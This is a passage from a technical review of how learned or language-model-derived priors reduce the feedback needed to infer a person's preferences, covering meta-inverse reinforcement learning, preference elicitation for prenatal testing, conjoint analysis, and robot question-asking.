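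estimate = (½)ᵏ·θ + (1 − (½)ᵏ)·ȳ

This is the same kind of weighted average, with θ in place of c, so stopping early acts as a prior, and each further step weakens it. One step gives the starting point and the data equal weight, as a prior worth n answers would. Two steps correspond to a prior worth n/3 answers, and three steps to one worth n/7. With five answers, these priors are worth 5, 1.7 and 0.7 answers.

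When a model has many weights, those that the demonstrations strongly constrain move quickly, while the others stay close to their starting values. Xu and colleagues cite a proof that, for linear models, these updates give the most probable weights under a Gaussian prior centred on θ. The width of the prior depends on the step size, the number of steps and the curvature of the misfit. They acknowledge that the match is only rough for a deep network.

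An ordinary prior counts as much as a fixed number of answers, so its influence fades as more arrive. The influence of MandRIL's starting point doesn't fade in this way, because MandRIL averages over the demonstrations and the size of a step doesn't grow with their number. In the example, one step gives the starting point half the weight whether there are 5 answers or 500. A developer who collects more feedback also has to take more steps to give ȳ more influence. Otherwise the extra feedback only makes ȳ more precise. Xu and colleagues took one or a few steps in training but found that results on new tasks kept improving up to 20 steps.

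### Five demonstrations in a simulated house

In the house experiment, a simulated robot either goes to an object or place, or picks up an object and carries it somewhere else. Its input is a panoramic view in which every object is already labeled by type. Xu and colleagues trained on 1,004 tasks, then tested on 236 new tasks in the same houses and 173 tasks in new houses, with five demonstrations per task.

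They compared MandRIL with two alternatives. One learned each task starting from random weights. The other used ordinary pre-training, which fits a single reward function to all the earlier tasks on average and then fine-tunes it on the new one. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Method | Carrying, same houses | Going, same houses | All, same houses | Carrying, unseen houses | Going, unseen houses | All, unseen houses |
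|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 42.4 | 87.9 | 65.4 | 48.1 | 89.9 | 76.5 |
| Ordinary pre-training | 37.3 | 83.7 | 60.8 | 38.3 | 89.7 | 73.3 |
| MandRIL | 52.3 | 90.7 | 77.3 | 56.3 | 91.0 | 82.6 |
| MandRIL before adapting | 6.0 | 35.3 | 20.7 | 4.3 | 34.6 | 25.3 |

MandRIL's overall figures don't fit its own results by task type. The overall rates in the other three rows match a mix of about 50% "going" tasks in the same houses and about 68% in unseen houses. With that mix, MandRIL's overall rates would be about 72% in the same houses and 80% in unseen houses, and its gains over learning from scratch would shrink from 12 and 6 points to about 6 and 3.5. The figures for each task type are probably more reliable. They show gains of 8 to 10 points for carrying and 1 to 3 for going somewhere, which was already easy.

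Learning from scratch did so well partly because the system has more to learn from than five demonstrations. While planning, it also processes every view in the house, about 2,258 images on average, none of which a person has to label.

### How long the advantage lasts

The house results compare methods at the same number of demonstrations, so Xu and colleagues' second domain, SpriteWorld, gives better evidence of how many demonstrations a prior saves. SpriteWorld is a grid seen from above, with images from a computer game. One of three objects is the goal, the other two are obstacles, and crossing dirt is penalised less than crossing grass. The system sees demonstrations in one layout and must then navigate another, so memorising the path doesn't help.

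MandRIL did well with fewer than ten demonstrations, even with objects that were not in its training data. Learning from scratch did as well as MandRIL once both had about 20 demonstrations. Since MandRIL needs at least one, it saved at most about 19 demonstrations per new task.

Newer work shows a pattern similar to the 2019 result. In *Generalize and Guide*, Liu and Zhang (2026) tested nine simulated tasks: a maze, block stacking and seven jobs for a robot arm. They provided 2 to 25 demonstrations of each new task and 200 of each earlier one. Their reward has two parts. The first is a network, trained on all the tasks, that takes one demonstration and predicts whether a given action belongs to the same task. The second rewards the robot for getting closer to states that an expert would visit, with distances estimated from the robot's own practice.

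The method succeeded 81.2% of the time on average, compared with 40.7% for the best alternative. Without the earlier tasks, the first part of the reward added little in most environments. With 200 demonstrations of the new task, the method averaged 85% on five tasks, compared with 70% for standard methods. Despite that gap, Liu and Zhang conclude in their appendix that the method no longer has a clear advantage, because so many demonstrations cover the task well enough by themselves.

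Liu and Zhang also tested PEMIRL, another meta-learning method from 2019, which averaged only 11.0% even though it could practise in the earlier tasks' environments. They attribute this to meta-learning needing more practice than the fixed training budget allowed. They did not test MandRIL, but it has two nested loops of its own, and a method that reduces the number of demonstrations this way may need more computation.

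Learning from scratch sometimes never catches up with learning that starts from a prior. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pooled the behaviour of many simulated people, each with a different reward function. They assumed that each person's tendencies to choose one action over another are a mixture of a few shared patterns. They learned the patterns from the whole group's data, so each person's data only had to determine that person's mixture.

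In a driving simulation, learning about each person separately came close to the pooled method at 10,000 decisions per person, because a driver eventually meets most situations. The gap remained in a set of four rooms and in a simulated recommendation service. A viewer who watches only thrillers gives no direct evidence about documentaries, however many they watch. With 128 people and 500 decisions each, Tran and colleagues correlated the estimated rewards with the true ones in states that a person had not visited but others had. The pooled method's correlations were 0.88 for driving, 0.53 for the rooms and 0.78 for recommendations, compared with 0.74, 0.39 and 0.18 for separate learning with the same reward calculation.

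This was an easy test of the assumption because the simulated people's preferences differed along only four hidden dimensions. Tran and colleagues leave tests on real behaviour to future work. It is still plausible that a prior remains useful as long as it covers something missing from the person's own feedback.

### Why ordinary pre-training did worse than none

Ordinary pre-training on the earlier tasks that MandRIL used did worse than starting from random weights, both in the houses and in SpriteWorld. This is called negative transfer. Pre-training on a single task made almost no difference in SpriteWorld, so the harm came from combining tasks.

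Xu and colleagues point out that ordinary pre-training fits one reward function to all the earlier tasks, while MandRIL learns one that adapts well to new tasks. In SpriteWorld, any given object is the goal in about a third of the tasks where it appears and an obstacle in the rest, so the single reward function that fits best treats every object as an obstacle. A new user's demonstrations then have to correct this for the goal object before they can teach the system anything else.

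The damage can also reach the network's earlier layers. Suppose the reward for reaching a cup is a × b, where b is how strongly the network responds to the sight of a cup and a is the reward attached to that response. The correct reward is +1 in half the earlier tasks and −1 in the other half. If training minimizes the average squared error across these tasks, the best value for the product is zero. Training therefore shrinks both a and b, so the network also responds less to the sight of a cup.

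Suppose a new user wants +1 and the system starts from a = 0. One step of size 0.1 brings the reward to 0.2·b², which covers 5% of the distance if b has shrunk to 0.5, 20% if b is 1, and all of it if b is about 2.2. Nothing in training on the average keeps the network's response to cups strong, since cups have no value on average. MandRIL's outer loop strengthens the response because it scores the reward function after the step. Xu and colleagues did not check their networks for this effect, but it would explain how the same data can help one method and hurt another.

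Pre-training on other tasks does not always hurt. Two of Liu and Zhang's alternatives copied the expert's actions without learning a reward. One used only demonstrations of the new task, and the other trained first on the earlier tasks and then on all the tasks together.

| New task | Success with new task only | Success with earlier tasks first |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 53.6% | 15.4% |
| Block stacking | 22.0% | 0.4% |
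| Opening a drawer | 30.5% | 57.2% |
| Unlocking a door | 28.7% | 61.4% |
| Pressing a button behind a wall | 38.0% | 69.0% |

In the maze and in block stacking, the earlier tasks had the same setting as the new task but a different goal, such as another ball to reach or another pair of blocks, so they required going to a different place. The earlier arm tasks were different jobs, such as closing a drawer or turning a dial, but they shared movements with the new ones. This fits the averaging explanation, though the two methods also had different network designs, and many of the margins of error are around 20 points.

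### From demonstrations to comparisons

In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) applied the same two loops to comparisons. The user sees two short clips of a robot and picks the better one, and the Bradley-Terry model links the choice to the total reward in each clip. They trained on ten simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark and tested on six new ones.

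Hejna and Sadigh compared their method with PEBBLE, a 2021 method by Lee, Smith and Abbeel that learns every task from scratch. PEBBLE's published budgets go up to 50,000 comparisons. Hejna and Sadigh used a twentieth of each budget, from 200 comparisons for closing a window to 2,500 for sweeping an object into a hole, and their method solved almost all the tasks nearly every time. PEBBLE learned nothing useful on these smaller budgets, but did about as well as their method on its full budgets. The "20 times fewer" figure therefore compares the two budgets they tried, and the number PEBBLE needs could lie anywhere between them. Their method also had more comparisons than it needed on three of the tasks, where halving its budget made little difference.

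Part of the gain came from how the system adapts. Whenever it receives new answers, it resets to the pre-trained weights and trains again on all the answers so far. A version that started from the same weights but then trained in the usual way generally beat PEBBLE, but it did worse than the full method.

All these labels were simulated by a program that looked up the true reward and always gave the correct answer, even when two clips looked alike. The tests with people were much smaller. One expert user, who already knew the benchmarks, gave 36 comparisons for steering a point to a goal, 48 for a two-jointed arm, 64 for closing a window and 100 for closing a door. PEBBLE received the same number for each task. Three more users repeated the two-jointed arm task.

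PEBBLE failed completely on the window task, and the pre-trained method did better on the arm task with all four users. The pre-trained method's performance began to drop when fewer than about 75% of a person's answers agreed with the intended goal. These tests support the claim that it does better with the same number of human labels, but they don't measure how many PEBBLE would have needed to match it. Hejna and Sadigh also ran their policies on a physical robot arm. The arm ended up closer to its targets than it did with PEBBLE, but the labels used to train those policies were simulated as well.

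In the human tests, the prior made the questions easier to answer, a benefit that doesn't show up with simulated labels. It led the robot to interact with objects early on, which gave the system clearer differences to ask about. In one case, the system asked the user to choose between a closed window and an open one, while PEBBLE at the same stage asked about two arm positions that were hard to tell apart. On the two Meta-World tasks, the user skipped fewer of the pre-trained method's questions and answered more of them correctly.

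The prior could also hinder learning. PEBBLE made some progress on a door-closing task, which a robot can complete by slamming its arm into the door. The pre-training tasks had favoured reaching for the handle first, and Hejna and Sadigh cite door closing as a case where pre-training constrained the reward model too much.

*FLoRA* (2025) starts from a reward model for a task that the robot can already do, and adapts it to the style a person prefers, often with fewer than 100 human comparisons. With so little data, other recent methods badly damaged the original reward model, so the robot could learn the style but no longer do the task. *FLoRA* keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) similarly learns a correction to a reward that an engineer wrote by hand.

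*Preference VLM* (2025) takes its prior from a model trained on images and text, and matches or beats PEBBLE on five Meta-World tasks with half the labels. This is a much smaller reduction than a factor of 20, but the method doesn't require a set of closely related robot tasks with known rewards. *PrefO2O* (2026) uses no human labels on the new task. It generates labels from patterns in earlier tasks, so it has no feedback to correct its mistakes if the new user's preferences don't fit those patterns.

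### Who paid for the prior

Hejna and Sadigh's ten earlier tasks had 25 variations each, with 6,000 comparisons per variation, for a total of 1.5 million labels. The six new tasks used 4,900 labels in total. Without the prior they would have needed 20 times as many, or 98,000, so the prior saved about 93,000 labels, or 15,500 per task. If earlier and new labels cost the same, the prior would pay for itself after about 97 new tasks. The earlier labels were free in this experiment because a program computed them from known rewards. A company that had to pay people for them would spend far more than it saved on six new tasks, unless a much smaller collection worked as well.

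The calculation for demonstrations gives a similar result. The house experiment used 1,004 earlier tasks, which would mean 5,020 demonstrations if each had five, as the new tasks did. For SpriteWorld, Xu and colleagues computed the best policy for each of 1,000 earlier tasks directly from its true reward, which is equivalent to having unlimited perfect demonstrations. If people gave the demonstrations instead, each earlier task would need at least two, one for each loop, or 2,000 in total. At a saving of no more than 19 demonstrations per new task, it would take over 100 new tasks to make up for those 2,000.

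Liu and Zhang used far fewer earlier tasks, three or ten, but with 200 demonstrations each, or 600 and 2,000 in total. Scripted controllers produced all the demonstrations. In block stacking, the benefit grew between two and four earlier tasks and then levelled off, so some problems may not need a thousand tasks.

Giving five demonstrations instead of 20 saves the new user work, however much data the earlier tasks required. Whether the developer also saves work depends on whether the earlier data would exist anyway and on how many similar tasks will follow. Similarity matters because a prior learned from the wrong tasks can be worse than none, and Hejna and Sadigh expect learning from scratch to work better on a task very unlike the earlier ones. A prior built from one person's own demonstrations avoids that risk, but that person then has to provide the earlier demonstrations as well.

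*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) needs the correct rewards for the earlier tasks as well as the behaviour, and trains a network to predict the rewards from the behaviour. If the network minimises squared error, its ideal output is the average reward among all the people who would have behaved that way. Ramachandran and Amir's random walk estimates the same kind of average, but from a handwritten prior and choice model. Supervised Reward Inference gets both from the data, so the demonstrators can be clumsy or simply point at what they want. However, new users have to behave like the people in the training data.

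Tran and colleagues pool the data of current users, so each person's ordinary behaviour helps to estimate the shared patterns, and each person gets a better estimate of their own preferences in return. Nobody gives feedback purely for the benefit of later users. For a new user, the system only has to learn that person's mixture of the shared patterns.

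## Asking people questions with a prior taken from other people or from a language model

A system that can question people directly can use a prior to decide which questions to skip and to guess the answers to questions it hasn't asked. In medicine and market research, such priors usually come from other people's answers. More recently, researchers have also taken them from language models, whose training text contains a lot about what people tend to want.

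### A prior from 51 women

*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes a system built to advise pregnant women on testing for Down's syndrome. A woman could have one of two tests, both of which raise the risk of miscarriage, or no test. The best plan depended on her age, which affects the chance of the syndrome, and on how she felt about the possible outcomes. Many clinicians instead assumed that all women had the same preferences and recommended testing to everyone over 35.

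Decision theorists call the value a person puts on an outcome its utility. It is a reward on a fixed scale, here from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. The usual way to measure it is the standard gamble. The person chooses between getting the outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. Her utility for the outcome is the p at which she has no preference between the two.

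Finding that point takes a series of questions for each outcome, and the model had 108 outcomes. Chajewska and Koller (2000), in *Utilities as Random Variables*, give a rate of about ten outcomes an hour, so a full interview would take about eleven hours. Practitioners told them that inconsistent answers become much more common after the first few questions.

Another research team had already interviewed 51 women about 22 of the outcomes. Chajewska and colleagues fitted a bell curve to these women's utilities and used it as the prior for the next patient. They would have preferred a prior that sorted women into groups and allowed utilities to be correlated, but 51 women were too few to estimate one reliably. The simpler prior therefore left out some likely correlations, such as between a woman's utilities for two outcomes that both involve a child with Down's syndrome.

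### What a question is worth

The system asks only whether a utility is above or below some threshold, and it can move to a different outcome after every answer. It picks the question with the highest value of information, which is the expected improvement in the plan:

value = P(yes) × (best plan's expected utility after "yes") + P(no) × (best plan's expected utility after "no") − (best plan's expected utility now)

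Suppose plan A has an expected utility of 0.6, and plan B leads to a single outcome whose utility u is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Plan B averages 0.5, so the system currently recommends A. If it asks whether u is above 0.6, the answer has a 40% chance of being "yes", in which case B averages 0.8. The expected utility becomes 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.68, a gain of 0.08. Asking whether u is above 0.5 would yield slightly more information in bits but a gain of only 0.075, because some of the "yes" answers would come from women who are better off with A. Chajewska and colleagues prove that the best threshold is always a point where two plans tie, so the system has only a short list of thresholds to check.

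Now suppose that all earlier patients had values of u between 0.1 and 0.5. No value in that range makes B the better plan, so the system never asks about u. This spares nearly everyone a question. But a woman whose u is 0.9 gets a plan worth only 0.6 to her, and because the system doesn't ask her, her feedback can't correct the prior.

The system also looks only one question ahead. If only two answers together would change the plan, each question on its own can appear worthless. Chajewska and colleagues accept this because planning whole sequences of questions would take too much computation.

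### Stopping after a few answers

To decide when to stop asking questions, the system draws many possible utility functions from its current distribution. For each one, it calculates how much better the best plan under that function would be than the current recommendation. It stops when the average difference falls below a threshold. Chajewska and colleagues fitted the prior to data from four-fifths of the women, tested it on the rest, and repeated this for each fifth and each possible age of the mother.

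| Threshold | Average number of questions | Most questions | Average loss in utility | Worst loss in utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 2.3–3.9 | 16 | 0.01–0.04 | 0.28 |
| Tighter | 5.9–9.0 | 16 | 0.001–0.015 | 0.087 |

The ranges cover different ages. The average losses are small, but a loss of 0.28 is more than a quarter of the distance between the best and worst outcomes. The stopping rule estimates the loss from the same distribution that produced the recommendation, so the questioning can end too early for a woman who differs from the earlier patients in ways the questions haven't covered. Chajewska and Koller suggest asking extra questions when a person's answers look improbable under the prior, which helps only if the answers so far reveal the difference.

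The system also treats every answer as certain, so one mistaken "yes" permanently rules out the woman's true utility. People make most of their mistakes when the threshold is close to their true utility, and the thresholds moved closer with each question. The average distance was 0.41 for the first question, 0.21 for the second and 0.13 for the third.

Much of the reduction from an eleven-hour interview to three questions comes from asking only what the decision requires, rather than from the prior. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* points out that an outcome that can't occur has no bearing on the choice, however strongly a person feels about it. An earlier paper, *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues, 1998), used the same collection of interviews and found that only four of 18 possible plans were best for any of 55 women.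 Two ideal yes-or-no questions would be enough to choose among four plans.

The 1998 method grouped women by their best plan and built a fixed tree of questions to place a new patient in a group. The paper's two trees require at most five or six questions per patient. The 2000 system's loss was similar to the 1998 method's at the looser threshold and much lower at the tighter one. Both methods relied on data from earlier patients, and Chajewska and colleagues did not test a version with a flat prior, so their results show that the whole system needs few questions but not how much of the saving comes from the prior.

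### More parameters than answers

Market researchers have a similar problem in conjoint analysis, where people rate or choose between hypothetical products and the researcher estimates how much each feature adds to a product's appeal. These amounts, called partworths, are the weights in a reward function. If the researcher estimates each person's partworths separately, that person has to give at least as many answers as there are partworths, because with fewer answers, infinitely many sets of partworths fit equally well.

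In *Hierarchical Bayes Conjoint Analysis*, Lenk, DeSarbo and colleagues (1996) tried to estimate how customers' preferences differ using shorter questionnaires. Sawtooth Software, which makes conjoint software, cites their work as evidence that the method can estimate an individual's preferences reasonably well even when that person gives fewer answers than there are parameters to estimate.

Hierarchical Bayes assumes that each person's partworths come from a bell curve for the whole population, with average μ and covariance Σ. It estimates μ and Σ from everyone's answers at the same time as it estimates the individuals. If people's answers differ only about as much as random error would make them differ, the estimated spread is narrow and each person's estimate stays close to the average. If they differ more, the spread widens and each person's own answers count for more. When μ, Σ and the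 noise variance σ² are known, the estimate for one person is

w = (XᵀX/σ² + Σ⁻¹)⁻¹ (Xᵀy/σ² + Σ⁻¹μ)

where X lists the features of the products the person rated and y lists the ratings. This extends the earlier single-weight formula to many weights. With too few answers, XᵀX has no inverse, and adding Σ⁻¹ gives it one. Chajewska and Koller derive the same formula for patients.

For example, suppose long battery life adds an average of 3 points to a phone's rating, with a standard deviation of 2 across people, and low weight adds an average of 1 point, with a standard deviation of 1. Ratings have a noise variance of 1. One person rates a phone with both features 8 points above a basic phone, which is 4 points more than the average person would. The formula divides those 4 extra points in proportion to the variances, which are 4 for battery life, 1 for low weight and 1 for noise. The person's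 estimate rises to 5.67 for battery life and 1.67 for low weight, and the remaining 0.67 counts as noise.

So one answer changes both estimates, but it can't show whether the division between them is right. Someone whose true partworths are 5 and 3 would give the same rating on average. The method would underestimate how much this person cares about weight, because such a strong preference for light phones is uncommon. A question about weight alone would correct the error, but a short questionnaire may not include one.

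### Who gains from the average

This pull towards the average is known as shrinkage. The single-weight example from earlier shows who benefits from it. There, a prior worth m answers improves the estimate for a person at distance δ from its centre whenever δ² is below 1/n + 2/m. If the prior is the true population curve, with variance τ², and each answer has noise variance 1, then m = 1/τ² and the condition becomes

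δ² < 1/n + 2τ²

The prior therefore makes estimates more accurate, on average, for anyone within about 1.41 standard deviations of the mean, however many answers they give. If people's preferences follow a bell curve, that is 84% of people. The prior can also help the other 16% when they have given few answers, but past some point an estimate based only on their own answers would be more accurate. Their errors eventually fade as they answer more questions, but people answer only a few in a typical survey, and a measure of average accuracy would hide this minority's losses.

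These numbers depend on preferences following a bell curve. *Modeling Multimodal Continuous Heterogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* (Chen and colleagues, 2017) considers preferences that cluster around several centres. If half of customers want a small phone and half want a large one, the average preference is indifference to size, and shrinkage pulls every customer's estimate towards it even though no customer is indifferent. Chajewska and Koller allow for several groups, and models with three groups fitted their patients' utilities best, although they warn that the sample was too small to establish the true structure.

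The researchers also compared estimates with and without the learned prior, which the three-question study did not do. The prior reduced the error in the estimated weights, but they simulated the people and gave the method the structure they had used to generate those people's preferences.

As in Tran and colleagues' pooled method, respondents supply the prior for one another, here through short questionnaires instead of 51 long interviews.

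### Features ranked by GPT-4

Fitting a population curve requires first collecting the population's answers, but a language model can suggest a prior without them. *Using large language models to suggest informative prior distributions in Bayesian regression* explores this approach for ordinary statistics and warns against relying on the models alone, because their outputs can be biased or false.

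Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had language models interview people in free-form conversation, and suggested adding an explicit measure of uncertainty. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, added such a measure in a system called OPEN, which they tested on recommending news articles.

GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance. Each feature's weight gets a bell-curve prior centred on zero, and the curve is at least ten times as wide for the top feature as for the bottom one. The prior therefore assumes only that readers feel more strongly about some features than about others, not that a reader likes or dislikes science. This is similar to the sparsity assumption but weaker.

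OPEN then scores all 990 questions that compare one pair of features with another pair, and picks the one with the highest expected information. GPT-4 turns it into an ordinary question with two sample articles. After each answer, OPEN updates the weights using the Bradley-Terry model. Because the prior is wider for highly ranked features, the ranking also affects which questions OPEN asks first.

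About 40 people tried each version of the system. They answered questions for five minutes and then chose between articles in 15 pairs taken from the *New York Times*. Handa and colleagues varied the parts separately:

- With the same questions, OPEN's predictions were better than those of GPT-4 reading the conversation, so explicit updating helped.
- With OPEN making the predictions in both cases, its questions did better than comparisons that GPT-4 chose, so the choice of question helped too.
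- When people saw the questions as lists of features instead of ordinary sentences, the results were significantly worse.

When GPT-4 made the predictions, its open-ended questions led to better predictions than comparisons did, but the full OPEN system still did best. One person who answered the open-ended questions felt that the chatbot had ignored much of their input, "as though it had its own 'agenda'".

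None of these versions replaced the ranked prior with a flat one, so the experiment shows the value of the updating and the questions but not of GPT-4's ranking. The score also makes the benefit of a prior hard to see, because it counts only improvement over each system's accuracy before the first answer. A system that guessed most readers' tastes correctly from the start would get no credit for it and would have less room to improve. Handa and colleagues did find that people's own rankings of the ten features predicted their choices less well than the learned weights did. A ranking made before the reader has said anything would probably predict those choices even less well than the reader's own.

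### Teaching a language model to update

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) varied the prior in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. A simulated user has one of five attitudes to each feature, from strongly preferring low values to strongly preferring high ones. This gives 624 possible users, excluding the one who has no preference on any feature.

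Because the list is short, a program called the Bayesian Assistant can apply Bayes' rule exactly. It starts with a uniform prior and discards any reward function that conflicts with the user's choices. Five choices among three flights can produce at most 3⁵ = 243 patterns, but the 624 users have more than 500 distinct rankings of flights. The choices therefore cannot distinguish all the rankings, and the prior still matters after the fifth round.

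Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned language models on conversations in which the Bayesian Assistant made the recommendations, including its early mistakes. For comparison, they trained other copies on the flights the users wanted. The table gives the percentage of correct recommendations for Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, and two reference points. Guessing would give 33%.

| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
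|---|---|---|
| Gemma, untuned | 37 | 37 |
| Gemma, trained on users' true choices | 50 | 61 |
| Gemma, trained on true choices with 40% replaced by wrong ones | 40 | 45 |
| Gemma, trained on the Bayesian Assistant with a uniform prior | 57 | 76 |
| Gemma, trained on the Bayesian Assistant with Gemma's own prior | 51 | 71 |
| Gemma, trained on the Bayesian Assistant with the opposite prior | 50 | 66 |
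| Human participants (48 of the simulated users) | 39 | 47 |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58 | 81 |

To get "Gemma's own prior", Qiu and colleagues asked the untuned model what users prefer before showing it any choices. The opposite prior reversed these preferences. Training raised final accuracy by 29 points even with the opposite prior, compared with 39 for the uniform prior. Most of the gain therefore came from learning to update, and the choice of prior accounted for 5 to 10 points. The four answers between the first and fifth rounds raised the uniform version's accuracy by 19 points, so a difference of 5 to 10 points is very roughly the gain from one or two answers.

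However, the test favoured the uniform prior, because the simulated users were spread evenly over all 624 types. A prior weighted towards people who like cheap flights is wrong when just as many users prefer expensive ones. The experiment could therefore show the harm from a mismatched prior but not the benefit of one that fits real travellers.

The trained models also did better on tasks where a prior about flights is of little use. On a simulated shopping site with real products, Gemma's accuracy was 54% untuned, 61% after training on users' true flight choices, and 73% after training on the Bayesian Assistant's flight recommendations. Training directly on shopping data gave 84%. The gain from flight training must therefore have come mainly from a better way of learning from choices.

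The Bayesian Assistant, which makes mistakes, is a better teacher than one that is always right. Random mistakes didn't help, as the third row of the table shows. The Bayesian Assistant is probably better because its guess in the first round depends only on what the conversation has revealed, so the model can learn to reproduce it, while the true choice depends on preferences the model can't know yet.

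A program generated all 6,240 training conversations, so they took up no one's time. New users still had to make choices before the models could learn their preferences.

### Better estimates or better use of them

A model can recommend the wrong flight because it inferred the user's preferences incorrectly, or because it inferred them correctly but failed to work out which flight fits them. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined the internals of Qiu and colleagues' models to distinguish these two errors. The version of Gemma trained on the Bayesian Assistant agreed with it 84% of the time, and the version trained on true choices agreed with it 69% of the time.

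They then trained simple linear readouts, known as probes, to recover each model's estimate of the user's preferences from its internal activity. When they fed these estimates into the exact formula for choosing a flight, agreement rose to 86% for the first model and 78% for the second. Using the estimates better closed about half of the 15-point gap, and the rest came from the estimates themselves. This split is approximate because a probe can miss information spread across many parts of the network.

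Tsvilodub and colleagues also overwrote these estimates, for example with the internal activity typical of a user who cares strongly about price. They then tested whether the recommendation changed when it should and stayed the same when it should. Random guessing would score about 50% on this test. The model trained on the Bayesian Assistant scored 77%, and the one trained on true choices scored 52%. When they gave each model the other's estimates, both scored 61%. A good prior is therefore of limited use if the model doesn't base its recommendations on it.

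### When the typical user is wrong

An untuned language model already has something like a prior about travellers. When Qiu and colleagues asked models about travellers' preferences, the answers from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger Google model than Gemma, favoured cheaper, shorter and earlier flights. Gemma's answers mostly showed no preference, apart from a moderate one for fewer stops. However, a model's answers may not match the prior it uses in practice.

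The untuned Gemma was less accurate for simulated users whose preferences were further from the average of its prior. Its accuracy in the last round fell by about 10 points for each unit of distance, and the distances ranged from 0 to about 2. In one example, the model kept giving high probability to reward functions that the user's choices had already ruled out. After Gemma was trained on the Bayesian Assistant, its accuracy no longer fell with distance. A prior that fit the user poorly therefore reduced final accuracy only when the model also failed to update on the user's choices.

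The prior was more useful with real people. Qiu and colleagues recruited 500 participants, who stated their preferences and then chose a flight from each of five sets. The untuned models predicted these choices well almost from the start. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to travellers being predictable, since most want cheaper flights. Only the trained models improved as they were given more choices, and they clearly outperformed the untuned models in just some of the model families.

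People's choices often conflicted with their stated preferences, which was part of the difficulty. This especially hurt the Bayesian Assistant, because it discards a reward function after a single choice that conflicts with it. The trained language models predicted real people's choices better than the Bayesian Assistant did. Among participants whose choices always matched their stated preferences, the trained model did much better than the untuned one.

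## A robot that repairs its prior before asking questions

A robot can also get its prior from its user, by collecting demonstrations before it asks for comparisons. In Bıyık and colleagues' tests with simulated users, one demonstration and 10 comparisons gave as accurate an estimate of the user's preferences as 20 to 35 comparisons alone, depending on the task. More demonstrations didn't always help. With a simulated robot arm, which is hard to steer well, three demonstrations were better than none but worse than one, because the extra ones made the robot more confident in the wrong preference weights.

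Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, try to repair such a prior before the robot asks its first question. They start from the idea that people teach some preferences more carefully than others. Someone guiding a robot arm that carries coffee may keep the cup upright and away from the laptop every time, but pay little attention to how close it passes to another person. The demonstrations then accurately reflect the user's preference about the laptop but misrepresent their preference about distance from the other person.

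### Finding what the demonstrations neglected

The diagnosis comes from an earlier paper by the same researchers, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026). It relies mainly on how much each feature varies between demonstrations. If someone is paying attention to the distance to the laptop, they will keep it similar each time; otherwise it will vary more.

Some features normally vary more than others, so the researchers first simulate demonstrators for every combination of features a person could attend to. They record how much each feature varies when the demonstrator attends to it and when the demonstrator neglects it. The system then looks for the set of neglected features that best explains the variation in a real person's demonstrations.

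High variation has two possible causes, because the choice model gives each feature its own reliability β:

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁ + β₂w₂φ₂ + … + βₖwₖφₖ)

Only the products of β and w appear in the formula, so demonstrations alone can't show why a product is near zero. The person may not care about the feature (w is zero), or they may care but not have been attending to it (β is zero).

A language model, GPT-5.2, helps to separate them. It reads a description of the task and judges whether a typical person would consider each feature necessary. In the coffee task, the relevant features are the distances to the laptop and the person, the height above the table and the tilt of the cup. The distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker are irrelevant. These judgments are an assumption about human preferences, but they cover only which features matter, not how much or in which direction.

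### Editing the belief

Merker and colleagues draw likely weights from the robot's belief after the demonstrations and fit a Gaussian to them. They then edit its mean and its precision, which is one divided by the variance and measures confidence:

- For well-taught features, they keep the mean and the precision.
- For neglected features, they set both to zero, so that the prior favours no value.
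- For irrelevant features, they set the mean to zero and the precision to c·τ. Here τ is the median precision of the well-taught features, and c is the share of ten language-model votes that called the feature irrelevant.

They also remove correlations between the three groups. The full weight vector can't be longer than 1, which bounds the flat part of the belief.

Suppose the demonstrations happened to pass close to the person and far from the apple, and nine of the ten votes are that the apple is irrelevant. The table shows invented beliefs for this case, their standard deviations, and the expected information from a question about each feature. The expected information is calculated with the earlier formula, using β = 1 and two trajectories that differ by 5 units in that feature alone.

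| Distance to | Belief before editing | Information from a question | Belief after editing | Information from a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop (well taught) | 0.6 ± 0.1 | 0.01 bits | 0.6 ± 0.1 | 0.01 bits |
| Person (neglected) | −0.2 ± 0.15 | 0.07 bits | Anything from −0.8 to 0.8 | 0.45 bits |
| Apple (irrelevant) | 0.25 ± 0.2 | 0.11 bits | 0 ± 0.11 | 0.05 bits |

The edit changes the robot's best question from one about the apple to one about the person, which now ranks first by a wide margin. Nobody has to tell the robot which feature to ask about, because the formula gives higher scores to questions whose answers are uncertain.

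The edit also leaves the robot less to unlearn. The original belief gives odds of about ten to one that the user wants the robot closer to people. If each answer to the contrary shifts the odds by a factor of 2.7, as in the coffee robot example, it takes two or three answers to bring them back to even. The edited belief starts at even odds. A designer could go further and assume that nearly everyone wants a robot to keep its distance from people, which would save more questions when true. Merker and colleagues instead let the robot learn this preference from the user's answers.

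This prior requires no labels from other people, unlike priors learned from earlier tasks. The user supplies the demonstrations, and the rest comes from simulation and the language model.

### Twenty simulated cases

Merker and colleagues tested the method on the coffee task and on a second task, in which the arm carries a sharp utensil past a stove, a person and an overhead rack. Each task had four relevant features and four irrelevant ones. A simulated user gave ten demonstrations that ignored either one or two of the relevant features, and then answered comparisons. There are four ways to ignore one feature and six ways to ignore two, which makes ten cases per task and 20 in total.

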